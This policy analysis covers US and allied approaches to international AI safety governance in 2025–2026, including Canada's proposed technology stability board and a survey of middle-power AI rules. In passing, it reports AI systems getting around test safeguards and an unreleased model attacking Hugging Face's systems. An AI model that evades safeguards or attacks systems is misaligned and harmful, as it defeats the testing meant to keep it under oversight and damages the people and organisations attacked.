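France hosted an AI summit in February 2025, three weeks after President Trump returned to office. About 60 countries, including China, India, Canada and Japan, signed its declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry, and warned other governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. Britain said that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. This complaint had some substance, because the declaration contained little about the dangers of frontier models, although some campaigners suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. Refusing to sign was therefore weak evidence of opposition to safety work, and Britain went on testing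 models more thoroughly than most of the countries that signed.

The United States also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026, after backing the first in January 2025. The report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong, and recommends no policies. About 30 countries and international organizations backed the second edition, including Britain, China and the EU. The administration does not appear to have given a public reason for declining. This refusal is harder to explain by the text than the previous one, because backing a review of research would not have committed the United States to any obligation it might have wanted to avoid.

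Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, explained the general US position at a summit in New Delhi the same month, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to EconoTimes. The United States still signed the summit's declaration, which was voluntary and loosely worded.

In September 2026, American officials and AI executives also asked the G20, the group of large economies that the United States chaired that year, not to regulate AI (TechRadar, *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said his government had "observed exactly what the U.S. position was" and would keep its own rules (Hemmadi, 2026, *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules*).

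Twenty countries issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly on 22 September calling for stronger oversight of AI. The same day, Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

American officials have made two different objections. Vance's warning about regulation applies to any strict rule, including one that a country adopts alone. Kratsios and Trump objected to international control, an objection that leaves room for deals between individual governments. A proposal without binding rules or a new global body might avoid both objections, but it would also lack most of what makes governance effective.

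### American cooperation that counts the other way

The United States still takes part in some joint work. It remains in the International Network, it tested Kimi K3 with Britain, and at Evian it endorsed the G7's language on impartial evaluations. It has also worked on AI through the Financial Stability Board, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that has drafted a report on how banks and other financial firms should adopt AI responsibly. In July, Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve said that the final version would be an American contribution to the G20 (Bowman (2026), in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*). The report concerns firms that use AI and doesn't oblige frontier labs to do anything, which probably made it easier to support.

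The administration has also been willing to work with China. After Trump and Xi agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a warning system (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Bessent dismissed "alarmism" about AI but called closer cooperation with China desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*). The administration therefore has no objection in principle to sharing warnings with other countries. It seems to choose partners by how dangerous their AI could be to Americans, and few allies have AI that is dangerous enough.

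At home, the United States has preferred agreements with the labs. Six labs signed a White House accord in September, and a body called the Super Intelligence Force is to put it into practice. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own organization to write safety and security standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that this lets the companies decide how far their own oversight should go. The accord also gives no other government a role, so an allied regulator, such as Britain's or Canada's, would have to learn about a lab's safety standards from the lab or from Washington.

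### Canada's Technology Stability Board

The most ambitious allied proposal came partly from an American lab. At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a forum where countries could agree on standards for AI. An OpenAI executive quoted in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) said that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared it to the Financial Stability Board. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort, and Carney reportedly accepted that it could, even though the suspension of Fable 5 was still in force.

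By September Canada was calling the idea a "technology stability board". Solomon discussed it with other G20 countries on 18 September and with G7 ministers on 22 September, the day of Trump's speech. He said the board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Canada has not published a list of intended members, a budget or a draft charter, but Solomon's choice of governments to approach suggests that Canada wants the G7 to join first and then more of the G20, which includes China.

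Carney knows the model well, since he chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The board's members agree on standards, review how well each country applies them and publish the results. The board can't give orders to a bank or a government, so national regulators do the enforcing. Each year it lists the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. An AI version could list the AI models that need the closest supervision and leave each member to impose the extra duties.

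The comparison with the Financial Stability Board fails for the function Solomon described, testing models before release. The Financial Stability Board doesn't inspect banks, and it works because its members already have regulators with the power to do so. An AI board that tested models would need access to them, and nearly all of the relevant ones belong to American companies. Without the United States, it could review how its members test AI, but it could not require an American company to hand over an unreleased model.

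Support for the board has come mostly from outside governments. In the open letter that Uuk describes, the research groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU's leaders in November to back the board. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Solomon has said that Canada is working "alongside" its partners, but no other government appears to have publicly committed to joining. When asked in September whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules on chatbots, and a $150 million investment in Bengio's research on safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026).

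The US government does not appear to have responded specifically to the board. Trump's speech at the UN suggests the government would refuse to give a new body any authority over American labs, but it might tolerate a looser forum like the one Altman proposed.

On 3 December Solomon said that governments had to set something up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). He and Carney were still promoting the idea to other governments (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*), so the board did not yet exist almost six months after Evian. American reluctance is one likely reason. Another is that Canada has been vague about what the board would do and unwilling to say that it is in charge.

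### Statements and partnerships without Washington

The 20 countries that made the UN statement, including Canada, Finland, Norway, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey, went further than the G7 had. They said that AI systems had recently got around test safeguards and broken into real systems. The Canadian Press reported that they asked UN members to consider a new global body that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments when AI reached certain levels of ability. Checking compliance would be the hardest of these tasks, because inspectors would have to verify claims about models and data centres that are mostly American or Chinese. The statement only asks governments to explore the idea, so the signatories did not have to agree to inspections of their laboratories.

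France followed with the Paris Call on 9 November. It commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, technical standards that keep up with the models, and a public repository of non-sensitive test methods and results (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The Call builds on the International Network, to which the United States belongs. President Macron said that participants in the talks, about 50 people in Paris and online, had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*).

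Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call on the first day, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and the US government did not. Some American labs were evidently willing to make promises to allied governments even though their own government took no part. The promises include mechanisms for shutting models down, but they are soft, and the French group CeSIA said that the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

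Most of America's allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, hadn't signed the French call either, although it remained open to new signatures. The American refusal didn't prevent them from signing. They may have needed more time, disliked parts of the text, or wished to avoid annoying Washington. Only the last reason would make American policy responsible for their absence, and none of the three is distrust of the United States.

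Canada and the EU began working together before the disputes of 2026. At a G7 ministers' meeting in Montreal in December 2025, they signed one agreement on the adoption and responsible development of AI and another on digital credentials. The EU and the United States were deeply divided over AI regulation at the time (Karadeglija, 2025). Solomon, speaking beside EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, talked about leading with shared values and trust, according to CKOM. Canada also signed an agreement with Germany on AI, quantum technology, digital sovereignty and infrastructure. These partnerships make it easier to agree on rules and spend money together, but neither Canada nor the EU can give the other access to a frontier model that it doesn't have itself.

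Carney, who had called at Davos for middle powers to act together, met President Xi in China on 17 November. They agreed to cooperate on AI governance, apparently without deciding who would organize the work. In a speech in Shenzhen the next day, Carney called the lack of global governance "an enormous risk", according to The Guardian as quoted by EconoTimes. Canada was also renewing a currency-swap arrangement with China, so AI was one part of a wider effort to depend less on the United States. The meeting is better evidence that Canada is hedging than that China would accept any limits.

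The November 2026 US midterm elections may have changed the prospects for an agreement more than any of these meetings did. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. The EU then renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping a weakened Trump would be easier to persuade. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen thought working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though she expected it to take time.

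Congress has limited power to help allies. It shut Britain out of atomic cooperation in 1946 and passed a new law in 1958 to let Britain back in. The new Congress could fund joint testing or require the government to notify allies before it cuts off their access to a model. But Congress can't negotiate a treaty, and Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, can veto bills he opposes.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to establish a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, said protections were still fragmented and governments too often "are playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Britain,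 which stayed out of the Paris declaration in 2025, plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek shared principles and standards. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will need a text that the United States can accept.

### What twenty middle powers have adopted

Governments don't need American consent to pass laws at home. If the United States were the only obstacle, its allies should have strict domestic AI rules and weak international ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper from August 2026, makes it possible to test this prediction.

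Its five researchers examined 19 countries and the EU. The countries range from close American allies such as Australia, Britain and Japan to India, Nigeria and Peru, and none is home to a frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July they searched official gazettes, statutes, strategies and ministry guidance for provisions on general-purpose AI, accepting only original texts. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing risks to whole sectors or societies, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, banning certain uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. Where a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence.

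| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are in binding law | 22% |
| Binding instruments that don't define general-purpose AI | About three-quarters |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU with a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models | None |

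Most of these governments have written about the right subjects but have rarely created obligations. The duties they do impose usually fall on companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, because existing regulators already supervise those companies. Four in five of the bodies responsible had their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern. Bans are nearly four times as likely to cover what someone does with a system as what the system can do, so a regulator often has to wait for harm before it can act. Almost none of the public evaluation bodies can do more than report a bad result.

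The allies are responsible for some of this weakness. Washington did not prevent Britain, Canada or Japan from making evaluation compulsory for models sold on their territory. It may have discouraged them, as when the US Embassy warned Britain about the burden of new technology rules. But the survey covers countries with very different relations with the United States, and it found no such requirement in any of them outside the EU. These countries are more likely to share a lack of expertise, hopes of attracting AI companies and doubts about regulating models built abroad than to share distrust of the United States or American pressure.

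The counts are a fair measure of what governments have written into civilian rules, but not of how safe people are. One provision may matter more than 20 others, and a country can score well with guidance that nobody follows. France and Germany appear separately, although the EU's AI Act applies in both. The team chose countries partly for the languages its members could read, and it left out national security measures, which might include some of the most serious testing. It also excluded voluntary promises by companies, so the access that labs have given UK AISI would not count as a duty.

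### Which work can go ahead without the United States

The 2026 proposals include some tasks that allies can do alone and others that depend on the United States. The table separates them. Its entries are judgements based on who holds the models, laboratories and chips.

| Function | What allies can do alone | What they need from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Market rules | Set conditions for models sold on their territory | Little, unless it retaliates |
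| Safety research | Fund it and study open-weight models | Permission to use the newest models for some experiments |
| Incident alerts | Warn one another about attacks on their own territory | Help in tracing an attack to a lab |
| Testing before release | Test models built in allied countries | No objection to labs sharing models early |
| Checks inside labs | Inspect offices on their own territory | Consent to inspections in the United States |
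| Chip controls | License equipment that they make themselves | Control over American chip designs |

Market rules are the allies' strongest tool, as the AI Act demonstrates, but it is less clear how much they change the models themselves. Christoph (2026), cited in the twenty-jurisdiction survey, argues that AI rules won't spread as Europe's privacy law did. Companies had to rebuild their data systems to obey the privacy law, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, a lab can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe. Iradukunda (2025), also cited in the survey, argues however that the EU's Code of Practice sets safety measures for the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost too much. This argument is convincing for measures such as protecting a model's weights from theft, which benefit everyone once a lab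 has taken them, but less so for risk assessments, which a lab can write for one regulator and not show to another.

Research depends even less on the US government. Canada can fund Bengio's work whether or not the White House approves, and anyone can study open-weight models. Some experiments need the newest American models, but much work on how to test or control AI can start on weaker ones.

Allies could also build an alert system from what they observe themselves. Hugging Face, for example, announced the July attack on its systems five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. In those five days, an allied network could have passed the signs of the attack to hospitals and banks. It couldn't have told them whose model was responsible or whether the model was still loose, because only OpenAI could know that. An alert system without the labs would therefore help potential victims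 defend themselves but would do little to stop an attack at its source.

American policy most directly affects testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to accept independent evaluation when they signed the Paris Call, but in September the White House asked both companies to keep new models from British testers. A lab's promise to allies gives them little assurance if its own government asks it to wait. Allies could require tests as a condition of sale, which would protect their own customers, but a lab might use a model internally for months before selling it. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

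**Checks inside labs** depend on where the labs are. Most frontier development takes place in the United States, and American officials could keep foreign inspectors out. The main exception is Google DeepMind, headquartered in London. Parliament could give British inspectors a right to enter its offices and question its staff, but Google could still keep a model's weights on servers abroad, and might move sensitive work out of Britain if it disliked the law.

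Chip controls work best when the United States and its allies act together. The Dutch government can refuse to license exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, but it has no say over where Nvidia's exported chips go. An allied system without the United States could slow the construction of new chip factories, but it couldn't do much about a dangerous training run on chips that a data centre already has.

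A smaller Technology Stability Board could take on the first half of this list. It could agree on reporting terms, run the repository proposed in Paris, circulate alerts and publicly review its members' regulators. It could also test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, on the day they came out. It would then have a record to show if a later American administration wanted to join. But testing models before release, the job Solomon described, is in the second half of the list.

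### How to tell distrust from American policy

On the public record, American reluctance has been a larger obstacle to joint safety work than allied distrust. The United States turned down the Paris declaration, the scientific report and the calls at the UN, while no allied government appears to have rejected an American proposal for joint safety work because it distrusted Washington. The first American refusal came in February 2025, about a year before the Greenland dispute and 16 months before the suspension of Fable 5, so it can't have been a reaction to the distrust those events caused.

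But American refusals also hide what allies would have done. Suppose Washington rejects eight of ten proposals for joint work, and allies would have backed out of half of the ten because they didn't trust the United States. Only two proposals get far enough for allies to make that choice, so on average they back out of one. An observer would count eight American refusals and one allied refusal, although the allies would have refused five. The real record looks a good deal like this. It is also easy for a government to support an institution that it expects Washington to block.

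The two causes also reinforce each other. Each American refusal gives allies another reason to doubt American promises, and when allies turn to China or to sovereign technology, the United States has a reason to offer them less. A poll can't separate these effects, because distrust and American policy have changed at the same time, under the same president.

The clearest way to separate the effect of distrust from that of American policy would be to see what happened if the policy changed while distrust stayed high. The new Congress might bring about such a change. Suppose that in 2027 it required CAISI to offer every ally in the International Network the same terms for joint testing of unreleased models, and the administration complied. Trump would still be president, so allies would have little new reason to trust the White House. If Canada, France and Germany accepted as readily as Japan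 and South Korea, where far more people consider the United States reliable, American policy would have been the main obstacle. If the three distrustful governments stalled, or refused to show CAISI their own methods, while the other two went ahead, distrust would be the better explanation. Researchers would have to allow for differences in skill, since a country with few testers might also be slow to accept.

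Cooperation among allies offers a second comparison that doesn't depend on Congress. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Britain and Canada agreed at the 2025 G7 summit on a partnership between their AI safety institutes. If the two institutes exchange detailed findings about dangerous models but withhold the same findings from CAISI, they are probably worried about Washington. If they don't share such findings with each other either, the cause is more likely ordinary secrecy or contracts with the labs that forbid sharing. A yearly count of the reports each institute sent to the other and to CAISI would be enough to settle the question, so neither would need to publish the findings themselves.
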